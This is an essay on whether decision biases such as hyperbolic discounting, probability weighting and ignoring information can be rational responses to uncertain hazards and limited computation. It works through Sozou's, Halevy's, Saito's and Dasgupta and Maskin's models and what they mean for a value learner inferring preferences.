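# Are Decision Biases Rational Responses to Constraints? Hazards, Efficient Coding, Limited Computation and What a Value Learner Should Do

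## What counts as a decision bias, and what does it mean to explain one as rational?

A decision bias is a systematic way in which people's judgements or choices depart from a standard of good decision-making. Unlike an isolated error, a bias pushes many people in the same direction and reappears when researchers repeat the experiment. Psychologists have reported dozens since the early 1970s, including three that affect many everyday decisions. People discount rewards steeply over short delays and more gently over longer ones, give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, and use rules of thumb that ignore available information.

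Most textbooks treat these patterns as human errors, but some economists, psychologists and neuroscientists argue that promised rewards sometimes fall through, brains represent numbers with limited precision, and thinking takes time that could be spent on something else. Someone who dealt sensibly with those conditions, they argue, might show much the same patterns. Judging that claim takes care because a bias exists only relative to a standard. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, point out that researchers on "heuristics and biases", the programme of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, define an error as a gap between people's reasoning and the classical rules of probability and statistics. Anyone who doubts that those rules are the right standard will also doubt that the gap is an error.

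### The benchmarks for risk and time

For choices under risk the standard is expected utility. A person multiplies how good each possible outcome would be by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total:

V = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Each x is an outcome, each p is its probability, and u is a number for how good the outcome is to this person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives an example in which one gamble offers even chances of losing €10 and winning €20, and another has the same outcomes but a two-thirds chance of losing. For someone who cares only about the money, the even gamble is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5 and the other is worth €0, so she takes the even one.

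The numbers u are up to her, so someone who dreads losing €10 may turn down both gambles without breaking any rule. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a suitable u exists for anyone whose preferences meet three conditions: she can rank any two gambles and her rankings never form a cycle, she finds no outcome infinitely better than another, and she does not change her ranking of two gambles when both become part of the same larger lottery. The benchmark therefore requires consistent preferences, not particular tastes. It also requires her to take probabilities at face value, so a 5% chance counts for exactly 5%.

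The standard for choices over time is exponential discounting. A reward that arrives after t days is worth δᵗ times its immediate value, where δ is a constant a little below one. If δ = 0.95 and value is proportional to money, $100 in 30 days is worth about $21.50 today and $110 in 31 days is worth about $22.40, so the larger sum is worth more. The same is true when the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, since 0.95 × 110 = 104.5. The shared 30-day wait reduces both values by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger.

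Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the main argument for this rule. He imagined a consumer who makes a spending plan and can reconsider it later. He proved that if the weight she gives a future date depends only on how far away it is, she will keep confirming her original plan only if she discounts at a constant rate. Economists use the term dynamic consistency for carrying out an earlier plan when nothing relevant has changed except the passing of time.

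Exponential discounting is a shakier test of rationality than expected utility. The economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced the model in 1937, denied that it had any connection with welfare and thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave that way. Strotz saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person whose later preferences conflict with her present ones, as long as she takes the conflict into account, for instance by committing herself in advance, as Odysseus did. Strotz also left risk out of his analysis, but the best-known defence of steep early discounting relies on it.

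### Three departures

Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, describe the classic departure from constant discounting. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. No constant daily discount factor δ can produce both choices, because each depends only on whether 110 × δ exceeds 100.

Hyperbolic discounting can produce preference reversals, in which a person's choice between two rewards flips as the rewards get closer. A reward at delay t is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its immediate value, so impatience is greatest at short delays. Suppose k is 0.2 per day, an extreme rate that keeps the arithmetic simple, and a person can have $100 on one day or $110 the day after. A month ahead, the two sums are worth $14.30 and $15.30 to her, so she plans to wait for the $110. Five days before the $100 is due, they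 are worth $50 each. After that the $100 is worth more, and on the day itself she compares $100 with $91.70 and takes the $100.

Discount rates also fall with delay when experimenters ask people to name amounts. Frederick and colleagues report a 1981 study in which Richard Thaler asked people what sum in a month, a year or ten years would be as good as $15 now. The median answers, $20, $50 and $100, imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. There are two reasons to be careful with such data. In the reversal experiments that Frederick and colleagues cite, people faced both pairs at the same time, so the experiments did not test whether anyone would change their mind after thirty days. And when Daniel Read split a two-year wait into three eight-month stretches, he found roughly the same rate in each stretch, but a lower rate when he asked about the two years as a whole. Some of the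 apparent fall in impatience may therefore come from how finely the question divides the time.

For risk, the main evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992). They had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, and worked out from the choices what each gamble was worth in cash. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff, and a 95% chance at $78, well below its average payoff. Tversky and Kahneman summarised the pattern with a weighting function:

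w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, each probability's weight equals the probability itself. Their median estimate for gains was 0.61, which gives a 5% chance a weight of about 13% and a 95% chance a weight of about 79%. Plotted against the true probability, the weights form an inverse S that crosses the diagonal at about one third and is steepest at the ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this steepness with an imagined game of Russian roulette, in which people would pay more to reduce the number of bullets from one to none than from four to three.

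The third pattern is ignoring available information. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger, and she uses Take The Best, a rule that Gigerenzer and Goldstein turned into an explicit procedure. If she recognises only one city, she picks it. If she recognises both, she checks the clue she trusts most, and if it separates the cities, she picks the one it favours. Otherwise she moves to the next clue, and she guesses if she runs out. One clue is whether a city has a football team in the top division. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that, among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with a team was larger in 87% of the pairs where only one had a team. If she reaches this clue and only one city has a team, she picks that city and ignores whatever else she knows about universities, railway lines or state capitals. A textbook statistician would weigh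 all the clues, since several weak ones can together outweigh a strong one.

### Four readings of one choice

Knowing that a choice departs from a benchmark is not enough to know why the person made it. Suppose a woman is selling her bicycle. One buyer offers $100 today, and another offers $110 and will collect the bicycle tomorrow. She takes the $100. At face value, her choice implies an interest rate of 10% per day, which no bank could charge.

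Perhaps she wants the money now because her friends are going out tonight and she would like to join them. In that case the choice reflects what she values, and there is no mistake to correct. Or perhaps she doubts that the second buyer will turn up. If she puts the chance below 10 in 11, the cash has the higher expected value even if she isn't impatient. But this makes her choice rational only if her doubt fits the evidence she has. If she distrusts strangers without reason, the mistake is in her belief instead of her choice.

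She may also have a full day and no doubts about the buyer, but accept the first fair offer out of habit, or because the two prices feel about the same unless she makes the effort to compare them. Her choice then reflects a limit on perception or computation. Finally, the choice may be a plain error. She had time, trusted the buyer and meant to hold out for the best price, but she said yes on reflex and regretted it within the hour. She made the same choice as the busy seller, but she could have decided better without any extra time or effort.

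These distinctions appear in research on all three patterns. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including uncertainty, and reserve "time preference" for preferring utility sooner simply because it is sooner. The idea that danger makes people care less about the future is much older than the laboratory evidence. The Scottish economist John Rae wrote in 1834 that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals", and contrasted them with frugal people in safe occupations and healthy countries. Probability weighting also has two interpretations. Many researchers treat it as miscalibration, a mistaken sense of how likely things are. On another view, people know the stated probability but prefer to act as if it were different, so the weights are part of their preferences.

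People's views of their own choices are limited evidence about whether those choices are errors. According to Frederick and colleagues, people do not generally regard their departures from exponential discounting as mistakes, whereas many of the better-known violations of expected utility conflict with principles people think they should follow. People can endorse bad habits, but if someone still stands by a choice after the benchmark has been explained to her, a slip is no longer the obvious explanation.

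### Two families of defence

To explain a bias as rational is to show that it is the best response to a clearly stated problem. One family of explanations revises the experimenter's description of the problem. The experimenter thought the $110 was certain, but the participant did not, because of her long experience with promises. Once the description includes that risk, her choice satisfies the ordinary benchmark.

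The other family of explanations keeps the problem the same but assumes that the chooser has limited precision, time or memory, and that no procedure available to her would do better overall. This justifies her way of deciding, but the choice itself can still be improvable, meaning that a planner with the same information and goals but perfect optimisation would change it. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example in 1967. To comply fully with the theory of rational choice, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit, which would be a waste if the computation cost more than the prize.

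Both families go back to Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who coined the term "bounded rationality". In 1955 he proposed to replace "economic man" with behaviour compatible with the information and computing power that organisms have in their actual environments. He later compared the environment and the mind's computing power to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Simon took as given an environment, a limited mind and an aspiration level, which is a threshold for what is good enough, and did not ask for an optimum. His decision-maker "satisfices": she looks through the options until one meets the threshold and then stops. In an example from *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), a person who wants to win at least $5 takes the second of seven gambles because its payoffs all lie between $5.50 and $9.75, and does not look at the remaining five.

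In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson developed rational analysis, which explains behaviour mainly by the environment to which the mind has adapted. The researcher specifies the goals of a mental process and a formal model of its environment, with as few assumptions as possible about computing limits. The researcher then derives the optimal behaviour, compares it with the data and revises the assumptions if it doesn't match. Lieder and Griffiths credit this method with good explanations of the gambler's fallacy and the confirmation bias, among others. In such cases, the laboratory task differed from the conditions to which people's strategies are suited, or the participants had different goals from those the experimenter intended.

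Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues took a different approach from Simon. They study what they call ecological rationality, the fit between a decision rule and the environment in which people use it. They take a set of simple rules and measure how accurate each is in a given environment and how little information it needs. This compares rules with one another but does not optimise. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as processes that ignore part of the information, and insist that how well they work has to be tested. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, go further and argue that under uncertainty a biased mind can do better than an unbiased one with a more demanding strategy. If they are right, ignoring information can help even when thinking takes no effort, so an account based on saving effort would miss part of the benefit.

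Computer scientists came to study the chooser's limits through engineering. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) took as given a particular machine and an environment that keeps changing while the machine computes, and they optimised the program. A program is bounded-optimal if the machine does at least as well with it as with any other program it could run. Some program always meets this standard, even when no program the machine can run is perfectly rational.

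Lieder and Griffiths applied the idea to people as resource rationality. They take as given what a person values, her environment, the elementary mental operations she can perform and the time and effort each one takes. They then look for the strategy with the best expected result after subtracting for the time and effort of thinking. They state this trade-off as an equation, but the person never has to solve it. On their account, her shortcuts come mostly from evolution, learning and childhood development.

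Even the inventors of the term "resource-rational" have not settled how much praise it implies. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of his 2018 doctoral thesis, presents resource rationality as a realistic normative standard by which people appear much less irrational than the literature on biases suggests. Two years later he and Griffiths called it a "methodological device" for turning assumptions about the mind into models, and denied that they had designed it as a new norm for assessing human judgement. This more modest version is easier to defend. A model in which a shortcut is optimal given certain constraints can predict behaviour very well and still leave open whether people would be better off without the shortcut.

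### Why a value learner needs to know

A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants from her choices, demonstrations or feedback, and then acts on the result. One standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, from behaviour. This requires a model of how behaviour follows from reward. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in the options' value. It allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. A learner that uses it and sees the woman sell bicycle after bicycle for cash will infer that she cares a great deal about having money today.

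Suppose she then lets the value learner sell things for her. If she wanted the money immediately, it should keep selling to whoever pays today. If she distrusted the buyer, it should take the $110 whenever the buyer leaves a deposit. If she was too busy to compare offers, it can compare them for her instead of copying her shortcut, because it doesn't have the same limit. If she made a mistake, it should not treat that mistake as a preference for quick sales and keep repeating it. Her original sale looks the same in all four cases, and it is hard to determine how well a longer record of her choices would distinguish them.

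## Does uncertainty about hazards make hyperbolic discounting rational?

The bicycle seller who takes $100 today because she doubts that the other buyer will come back is responding to a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a promised reward disappears. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a similar hazard for a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen on a bush that crows may strip at any moment. The bird should value berries that will ripen next week less than berries it can eat now, and the difference should be larger where crows are common.

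That explains why people discount, but not why they discount hyperbolically, because a constant, known risk of crows leads to exponential discounting. In *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998), Peter Sozou kept the hazard rate constant but assumed that the chooser doesn't know what it is.

### Averaging over an unknown hazard

If a reward has a known constant hazard rate λ, it survives a short stretch of time Δt with probability 1 − λΔt. To survive until t it has to survive every stretch before t, so these probabilities multiply. As the stretches get shorter, the product approaches

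S(t) = e^(−λt)

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the reward is still available at time t. A person who has no other reason for impatience and values money in proportion to its amount should multiply each delayed reward by S(t). If the hazard rate is a constant λ, her discount factor is e^(−λ) per unit of time, or about 0.905 a year for a hazard of 10% a year.

If she doesn't know λ, she can spread her belief over the possible hazards, with density p(λ), and average the survival curves that go with them:

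S(t) = ∫ p(λ) · e^(−λt) dλ

The integral runs over every λ from zero upwards. Sozou's best-known case uses the exponential density p(λ) = (1/k)·e^(−λ/k), which makes small hazards the likeliest and has mean k. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, retrace his argument with this density. The two exponentials combine into one, and the integral is easy:

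S(t) = (1/k) · ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) · 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. The constant k, which looked like a measure of impatience, is now the hazard rate she expects.

Suppose she expects a hazard of 10% a year. She then gives a reward ten years away a 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 chance of surviving, while someone certain that the hazard is 10% gives it e^(−1) = 0.37. Both start from the same average hazard, and their estimates for one year are almost the same (0.909 against 0.905), but her uncertainty makes her more hopeful about the distant future.

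An example with a hundred borrowers shows why uncertainty about the hazard raises the chance of long-run survival. Fifty are sound and never default, and the other fifty are shaky and default at a rate of 20% a year, so the average hazard starts at 10%. After ten years, all the sound borrowers and about seven of the shaky ones remain. That makes 57 survivors, compared with 37 if every borrower had a 10% hazard. The average hazard among the 57 is about 2.4%. It has fallen because shaky borrowers have dropped out, not because any borrower has become safer. A lender who can't tell the two types apart should therefore treat each year without a default as evidence that her borrower is sound.

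The same thing happens with Sozou's belief. By Bayes' rule, the density after the reward has survived to time t is proportional to the old density times the chance of surviving that long under each λ, which gives e^(−λ(1/k + t)). That is another exponential density, with mean

k / (1 + kt)

Her expected hazard starts at 10% a year and falls to 5% after ten years and 2.5% after thirty. For any belief about a constant hazard, the expected hazard falls at a rate equal to the belief's current variance, so it drops quickly when the person is very unsure and stays constant when they are certain.

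The hyperbola and the exponential belong to a single family. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, use a gamma distribution, a flexible bell or slope on the positive numbers, with mean h and shape n. The larger n is, the more tightly the belief clusters around h (its standard deviation is h/√n). Averaging then gives

S(t) = (1 + ht/n)^(−n)

With n = 1 the gamma distribution is Sozou's exponential density and the formula is the hyperbola. As n grows, the formula approaches e^(−ht). With a mean hazard of 10% a year, the chances of survival are:

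| Delay | Unsure (n = 1) | Fairly sure (n = 4) | Certain (n → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 30 years | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The mathematics is correct, but two of its assumptions matter. The first is that the belief about the hazard rate has an exponential density. Any uncertainty about a constant hazard makes the discount rate fall with delay, but only this density gives the exact curve 1/(1 + kt). Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that under the curve 1/(1 + kt)^n, a stream of rewards that never drops below some positive level has infinite total value when n is 1 or less. The exact hyperbola is the case n = 1, so someone with Sozou's belief and no other reason to discount should pay any price for $1 a year for as long as the payments last. Nobody would,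 so the exact hyperbola is best seen as a convenient approximation.

The derivation also assumes that the hazard stays the same for the whole wait. If a new hazard were drawn from the same density each year, the chance of surviving any given year would be 1/1.1. The chance of surviving ten years would be 0.39, and the discounting would be exponential. Surviving one year would give no information about the next year's hazard. So the derivation applies to a promise from a person whose reliability is a lasting trait, but much less to a crop that faces new weather every year.

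### Buying a gym membership

Sozou's argument explains well why some people take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer the $110 when both payments are delayed by a month. Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who makes such offers. If he hasn't broken his promise by the earlier date, he is less likely to break it a day later.

The person makes both of these choices today, though. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" for two different things. Sozou compares two problems that a person faces at the same time, one with near dates and one with distant dates. Economists who worry about broken resolutions compare one problem at two times, first when the rewards are distant and again when they are near. Only this second comparison tests dynamic consistency. We can't tell from a curve drawn from today's choices whether the person is dynamically consistent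 unless we also know how she will use that curve tomorrow.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, have an example in which the difference is easy to see. A woman can buy a gym membership now, which costs her 1 unit of value. In the next period she can exercise, which costs 16, and in the period after that she enjoys the benefits, worth 30. At any point she can go home and get 0 from then on. She discounts by 1/(1 + t), so the weights on the three periods are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. From the start, the whole plan is worth

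−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

She buys. Now she stands in the gym, and exercise is the immediate step. If she applies her curve afresh, today's weight is 1 again and tomorrow's is 1/2:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Going home is worth 0, so she quits. She has paid for a membership she doesn't use, and is worse off than if she had never bought it.

But suppose she discounts because the gym might close, which would spare her the exercise as well as cost her the benefits. She thinks the hazard is constant, doesn't know how high it is, and has Sozou's belief with a mean of 1 per period. At the outset she gives the gym a 1/2 chance of lasting one period and a 1/3 chance of lasting two. One period later it is still open. The chance that it lasts one more is now (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so exercising is worth

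−16 + 30 × 2/3 = +4

and she exercises. She started with the same curve and the same payoffs as the woman who quit, but she remembers that the curve was a belief, and she has learned something since she formed it.

Updating her weights can never make her abandon a plan. When she updates at date d, she divides the survival probability of every later date by S(d), and dividing all the values by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. The +4 is what the exercise and its benefits were worth to her at the start, −8 + 10 = +2, divided by 1/2.

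The woman who quits might instead believe that the gym's prospects are redrawn every period, so that its past survival is no evidence about its future. The chance of it lasting one more period is then always 1/2, and she is right to quit. But on that belief the chance of it lasting two periods is 1/4, so the original plan was worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 and she should not have bought the membership. Buying and then quitting is therefore not rational on either belief.

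Skalse and Abate restate Strotz's result, that only exponential discounting is consistent, as a property of the curve alone: someone's ranking of two streams of payoffs must stay the same when both start later. This becomes a claim about changing her mind only if she applies the same curve at every date, measuring delays from that date. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) calls preferences stationary if adding the same delay to two rewards never changes which one a person prefers. He calls them time-invariant if her ranking depends only on how far off the rewards are, not on the date when she chooses. Someone with time-invariant preferences is dynamically consistent only if those preferences are also stationary. The woman who quits has time-invariant preferences and is inconsistent. The woman who updates is consistent, but her preferences are not time-invariant, because her evidence about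 the gym depends on how long it has stayed open. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity none, which seems right, since there is nothing unreasonable about treating day 31 differently from tomorrow.

Halevy also tested these properties in experiments where people chose on more than one date. At least half of his subjects were dynamically consistent, and about a quarter of those had non-stationary preferences, the combination that hazards plus updating would produce. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. Neither version of the gym story fits them, because they changed their minds even though their choices on a single date showed no special pull towards the present.

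Computer scientists face the same choice in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Fedus and colleagues cited uncertainty about the hazard as their reason for building a program that discounts hyperbolically. Schultheis and colleagues note that its policy is static, meaning that it acts the same way in the same situation however long it has survived. They instead weight a reward at date t, seen from date d, by S(t)/S(d). Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use the corresponding step-by-step factors, which for k = 1 rise from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second and 10/11 at the tenth. Their program, which keeps track of the date, learned faster and earned more than the static one on a simple task, and the advantage carried over to Atari video games.

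### Azfar, Halevy and Saito on consistency

Sozou assumed no pure time preference, so a reward that was certain to arrive would be worth as much later as now. In *Rationalizing Hyperbolic Discounting* (1999), Omar Azfar added ordinary exponential impatience to the unknown constant hazard. The discount rate an observer would measure still falls with delay, and choices are still dynamically consistent. According to Halevy's *Diminishing Impatience* (2005), Azfar also noticed a closely related model in which choices are dynamically inconsistent. The economist Martin Weitzman had averaged over an unknown discount rate instead of an unknown hazard to argue that governments should discount the distant future at lower rates.

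The two averages are mathematically identical, but they change differently over time. If one committee member wants to discount at 1% a year and another at 9%, averaging their discount factors gives a rate that starts at 5% and falls towards 1% for distant dates, as with the borrowers. But risky borrowers default and drop out, while the impatient committee member is still there next year. If the committee averages again then, its rate for the coming year is back at 5%, and it may overturn its earlier plan. Uncertainty about hazards implies consistency because survival is evidence that the hazard is low, whereas the passing of a year doesn't show which committee member is right or what the discount rate should be.

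The committee could stay consistent by keeping the weights it set on the original date. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, make this point about group decisions generally. Unless one person dictates, a group's preferences can't be stationary, but they can be consistent if the group gives up time invariance. Millner and Heal argue that time-invariant preferences are often a poor ideal for a society.

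Halevy's 2005 paper generalises Sozou and Azfar to any pattern of hazards. His consumer has a stock of wealth to spend over an uncertain lifetime, where "lifetime" also covers the survival of a promise. She maximises expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule, and has a pure time preference δ that depends only on how far away a date is. At the start, the weight she gives date s is δ(s)·S(s). At a later date d, it is δ(s − d)·S(s)/S(d). She will stick to her plan only if the two sets of weights are proportional. S(s) cancels, so δ(s)/δ(s − d) must be the same for every s, which is true only if time preference is exponential.

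So consistency restricts her preference for earlier rewards but not the hazards, which can rise, fall or do both. Halevy then shows that a consistent person's measured impatience falls with delay if and only if the hazard she expects falls, because the measured rate is her constant time preference plus the hazard at that date. In his simplest case, people keep some promises and break the rest at once. Any delay then carries the same risk, so the first day of waiting reduces the reward's value to her by more than ordinary impatience would, while the four-hundredth reduces it only by ordinary impatience. If someone offers her the reward when the first date arrives, she learns that the promise was one that people keep and has no reason to change her mind.

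Both theorems are correct, but Halevy is less convincing when he applies them to death. An adult's risk of dying rises roughly exponentially with age, so he adds uncertainty about "frailty", a personal factor that multiplies the risk. Someone who keeps surviving infers that she is robust, and if she learns this fast enough, her expected hazard falls even as she ages. With Sozou's exponential belief, this happens only if her initial expected hazard exceeds the yearly growth rate of the risk. Tannira and Bettencourt put that growth rate at 9% a year in a model of retirement. She would therefore have to begin adult life expecting a yearly chance of dying above 9%, but even for Americans in their mid-sixties the chance is only 1% to 1.6%. Broken promises are a much more plausible explanation of hyperbolic discounting than mortality, though experiments are needed to show whether people's discounting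 follows the hazards they meet.

Psychologists and biologists had proposed that hazards explain dynamic inconsistency. Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, uses the consistency result to argue that they can't if people also maximise expected utility. In his model, someone chooses between two prizes due on different dates, and discounts only because she may die before collecting a prize or the prize may vanish first. He assumes that a prize today is certain, and that the chance p(t) of collecting one at date t falls steadily towards zero. If neither has happened by date d, that chance becomes p(t)/p(d). An expected-utility maximiser prefers x at date t to y at date s whenever p(t)·u(x) exceeds p(s)·u(y). Deciding at date d multiplies both sides by 1/p(d), so the date of the decision doesn't change her preference. This applies to both falling and unknown hazards,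 because averaging over unknown hazards still produces a p that starts at 1 and declines to zero.

Saito also proves that, under these assumptions and when time is continuous, a person switches from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as the sooner one approaches if and only if she shows the common ratio effect. This effect is one of the best-documented departures from expected utility. For example, she might prefer a sure $100 to an 80% chance of $140, but prefer a 20% chance of $140 to a 25% chance of $100. Expected utility forbids this pattern because the second pair of chances is the first pair divided by four. Now suppose a promise has a 25% chance of surviving until a date when it would pay $100, and a 20% chance of surviving until a later date when it would pay $140. From a distance she prefers the $140. If the promise still stands on the earlier date, the chances have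 risen to 100% and 80%, and she takes the $100.

There is some evidence for the connection. Saito cites an experiment by Thomas Epper, Helga Fehr-Duda and Adrian Bruhin in which the people who distorted probabilities most also had the most steeply falling discount rates, though he notes that a few other studies found no such correlation. But if this explanation is right, hazards cause preference reversals only when people also distort probabilities, so the reversals are only as rational as that distortion.

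Saito's result is fairly narrow because he gives both prizes the same survival function. If the prizes came from different people, news about one of those people might well change the chooser's ranking, but dynamic consistency allows her to respond to news.

Saito complains that most researchers who rely on hazards describe reversals between two choices made on the same date, and this has continued. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, argues that people who value their privacy but give away their data are responding sensibly to unknown risks. His example is a person who prefers $100 now to $150 in a year, but prefers $150 in 15 months to $100 in three months. He calls this a "choice reversal" and cites Sozou, Azfar and Halevy to show that a rational person can reverse her choices over time. But she makes both choices at the start, and the papers he cites imply that she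 would stick to each.

Cofone proposes a useful way to tell uncertainty from temptation, based on what people will pay for. A person who fears temptation should want to restrict her choices in advance, while a person who expects to learn more should want to keep her options open. In his online experiment on disclosing personal information, participants favored flexibility over precommitment. That fits uncertainty, but it also fits temptation that people don't foresee, since they wouldn't pay for protection against it. Some people do pay for precommitment. Strotz noted that people who tended to spend their Christmas savings early put the money into accounts they couldn't draw on. Someone who updates on hazards as Halevy's consumer does would have no reason to want such an account.

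### When the date itself is uncertain

Dasgupta and Maskin start from another reversal that unknown hazards can't explain, an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of tax paperwork on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but as April 1 approaches, many of them put it off. Suppose a taxpayer discounts the job because Congress might repeal the tax or an accountant brother-in-law might take over the work. If neither has happened by the end of March, she should think she is less likely to get out of the job than she did in February. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that Sozou's model predicts "just the opposite" of the reversal, because she should be even more resolved to finish on April 1.

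That is slightly too strong. In February she had already weighted the later date by the chance that the job, if it was still there on April 1, would outlast the next two weeks, and that chance is the same on March 31. She now expects more hours of work from either date, because the job can no longer go away before April 1, but her ranking of the dates and the ratio of their expected hours don't change. Their main point, that the model gives her no reason to procrastinate, still holds.

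They propose that the uncertainty is about when a reward will arrive, not whether it will. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The raspberries will probably ripen sooner, but the blackberries have more calories. Either fruit may ripen early. Crows remain a hazard, at a known and constant rate.

In an invented example, the raspberries are worth 100 calories and due on day 5, and the blackberries are worth 125 and due on day 10. Each bush has an 8% chance of ripening on any given day before its due date, and the crows' hazard is 10% a day. At the start, the blackberries are worth 72.4 calories to the bird and the raspberries 67.9, so it watches the blackberries. On day 5, if neither has ripened early, the raspberries are ready and worth 100, while the blackberries are worth 90.9. The bird's best plan is to switch to the raspberries during the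 third day.

The bird switches because the blackberries are attractive partly for their chance of ripening early. Until day 5, both bushes are equally likely to ripen on any day, and the blackberries provide 25 more calories if they do. Each day without ripe fruit reduces that advantage, until the main difference left is the long wait from day 5 to day 10, when crows may take the blackberries. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if the bird is ever indifferent between the bushes, it prefers the later, larger reward before that moment and the sooner, smaller one after it. They extend the proof to a wide range of ripening patterns, as long as the later fruit isn't much less likely to ripen early than the sooner one.

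The bird has done nothing wrong, though to an observer its switch looks exactly like a broken resolution. It could have foreseen the whole sequence on the first day, and would not have wanted anyone to stop it from switching. Saito nevertheless lists Dasgupta and Maskin's model as one that yields dynamically inconsistent behaviour under expected utility, which his theorem does not rule out here because the model's rewards have no fixed dates. Dasgupta and Maskin themselves describe the reversal as consistent in the situations that birds typically face.

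To explain inconsistency, they also assume that an animal can see how large a reward is and roughly when it is due, but not how likely it is to come early. Its evolved urges therefore suit the average bush. When an experimenter offers rewards at fixed times, the animal still has the urge to switch, but switching can be a mistake. They apply this to experiments by Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and George Ainslie in the 1970s, in which pigeons chose between a smaller, sooner portion of food and a larger, later one, and could change their choice before the food came. Pecking a third key at the start removed the chance to switch. Few birds used it in the early rounds. Later, many of those that had often switched to the smaller portion began to peck it and then waited for the larger one.

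The account fits these findings, but the argument doesn't quite work as stated. It assumes that the laboratory is unusual only in the chance of early arrival, and that waiting is the better choice there. With fixed dates, waiting is better only if the larger reward outweighs the extra days of hazard. In that case, an animal that hopes the reward might come early would feel no urge to switch, since that hope only makes waiting look better. With the numbers above and fixed dates, the blackberries are worth 46 calories at the start and the raspberries 61, so the bird was wrong to choose the blackberries and its switch corrects the error.

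The argument works if the hazard in the laboratory is unusual as well as the timing, since no crows raid a laboratory. The pigeon would then lose nothing by waiting, but an urge shaped by crows makes it take 100 calories instead of 125. Allowing rewards to come late sometimes, as Dasgupta and Maskin do in their general version, could also repair the argument. In either case, evolution has made the urge sensible on average, across the bushes that the animal's ancestors knew. The particular choice is still a mistake, and the birds that learned to peck the third key seem to have found a way to avoid it. Dasgupta and Maskin find it somewhat puzzling that evolution did not let animals turn off an urge that keeps misleading them.

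## Do people's discount rates follow the hazards they face?

If people discount because promised rewards sometimes fall through, their discount rates should roughly match the hazards they face. Death is the easiest hazard to check because actuaries have measured it. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone would produce discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in people and other animals.

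If hazards were the only reason Thaler's participants discounted, and they valued money in proportion to its amount, their median answers would imply that they thought a reward had a 25% chance of disappearing within a month, 70% within a year and 85% within ten years. The one-year figure is more than forty times the risk that an American in her mid-sixties will die within a year. No single curve of the form 1/(1 + kt) fits all three answers, because k, the expected hazard, would have to be 4 a year for the one-month answer and 0.57 for the ten-year answer.

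Not being paid is a more likely hazard than death. But participants would have to distrust researchers a great deal to think the researchers would probably fail to pay within a year, and we can't tell from the answers Thaler collected whether anyone did. A theorist who chooses the hazard after seeing the discount curve can fit almost any curve, so the most useful studies measure the hazard or change it.

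### When waiting stops paying

Tannira and Bettencourt think hazards are only part of the explanation, because a decision to wait also depends on how fast the reward grows. Suppose a reward is worth R(t) if a person collects it at time t, and her discount function is G(t). Its value to her now is R(t) × G(t), which rises as long as R's percentage growth rate exceeds her discount rate, the percentage rate at which G shrinks. She should therefore wait until the two rates are equal, then collect the reward.

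In their worked case, the reward grows by the same amount each day and the discount rate is a constant 5% a day. Suppose a woman has a jar that gains $1 a day. On day 5 it holds $5, so waiting one more day adds 20%. By day 20 another day adds only 5%, which no longer exceeds her discount rate, so she should empty the jar. If she has to choose on day 5 between $5 now and $25 on day 25, she waits, because the money grows fivefold while discounting cuts its value by a factor of only 2.7. If she has to choose on day 20 between $20 now and $25 on day 25, she takes the $20, because the money grows by a factor of 1.25 and she would need 1.28. She seems less patient on day 20, but her discount rate is still 5%.

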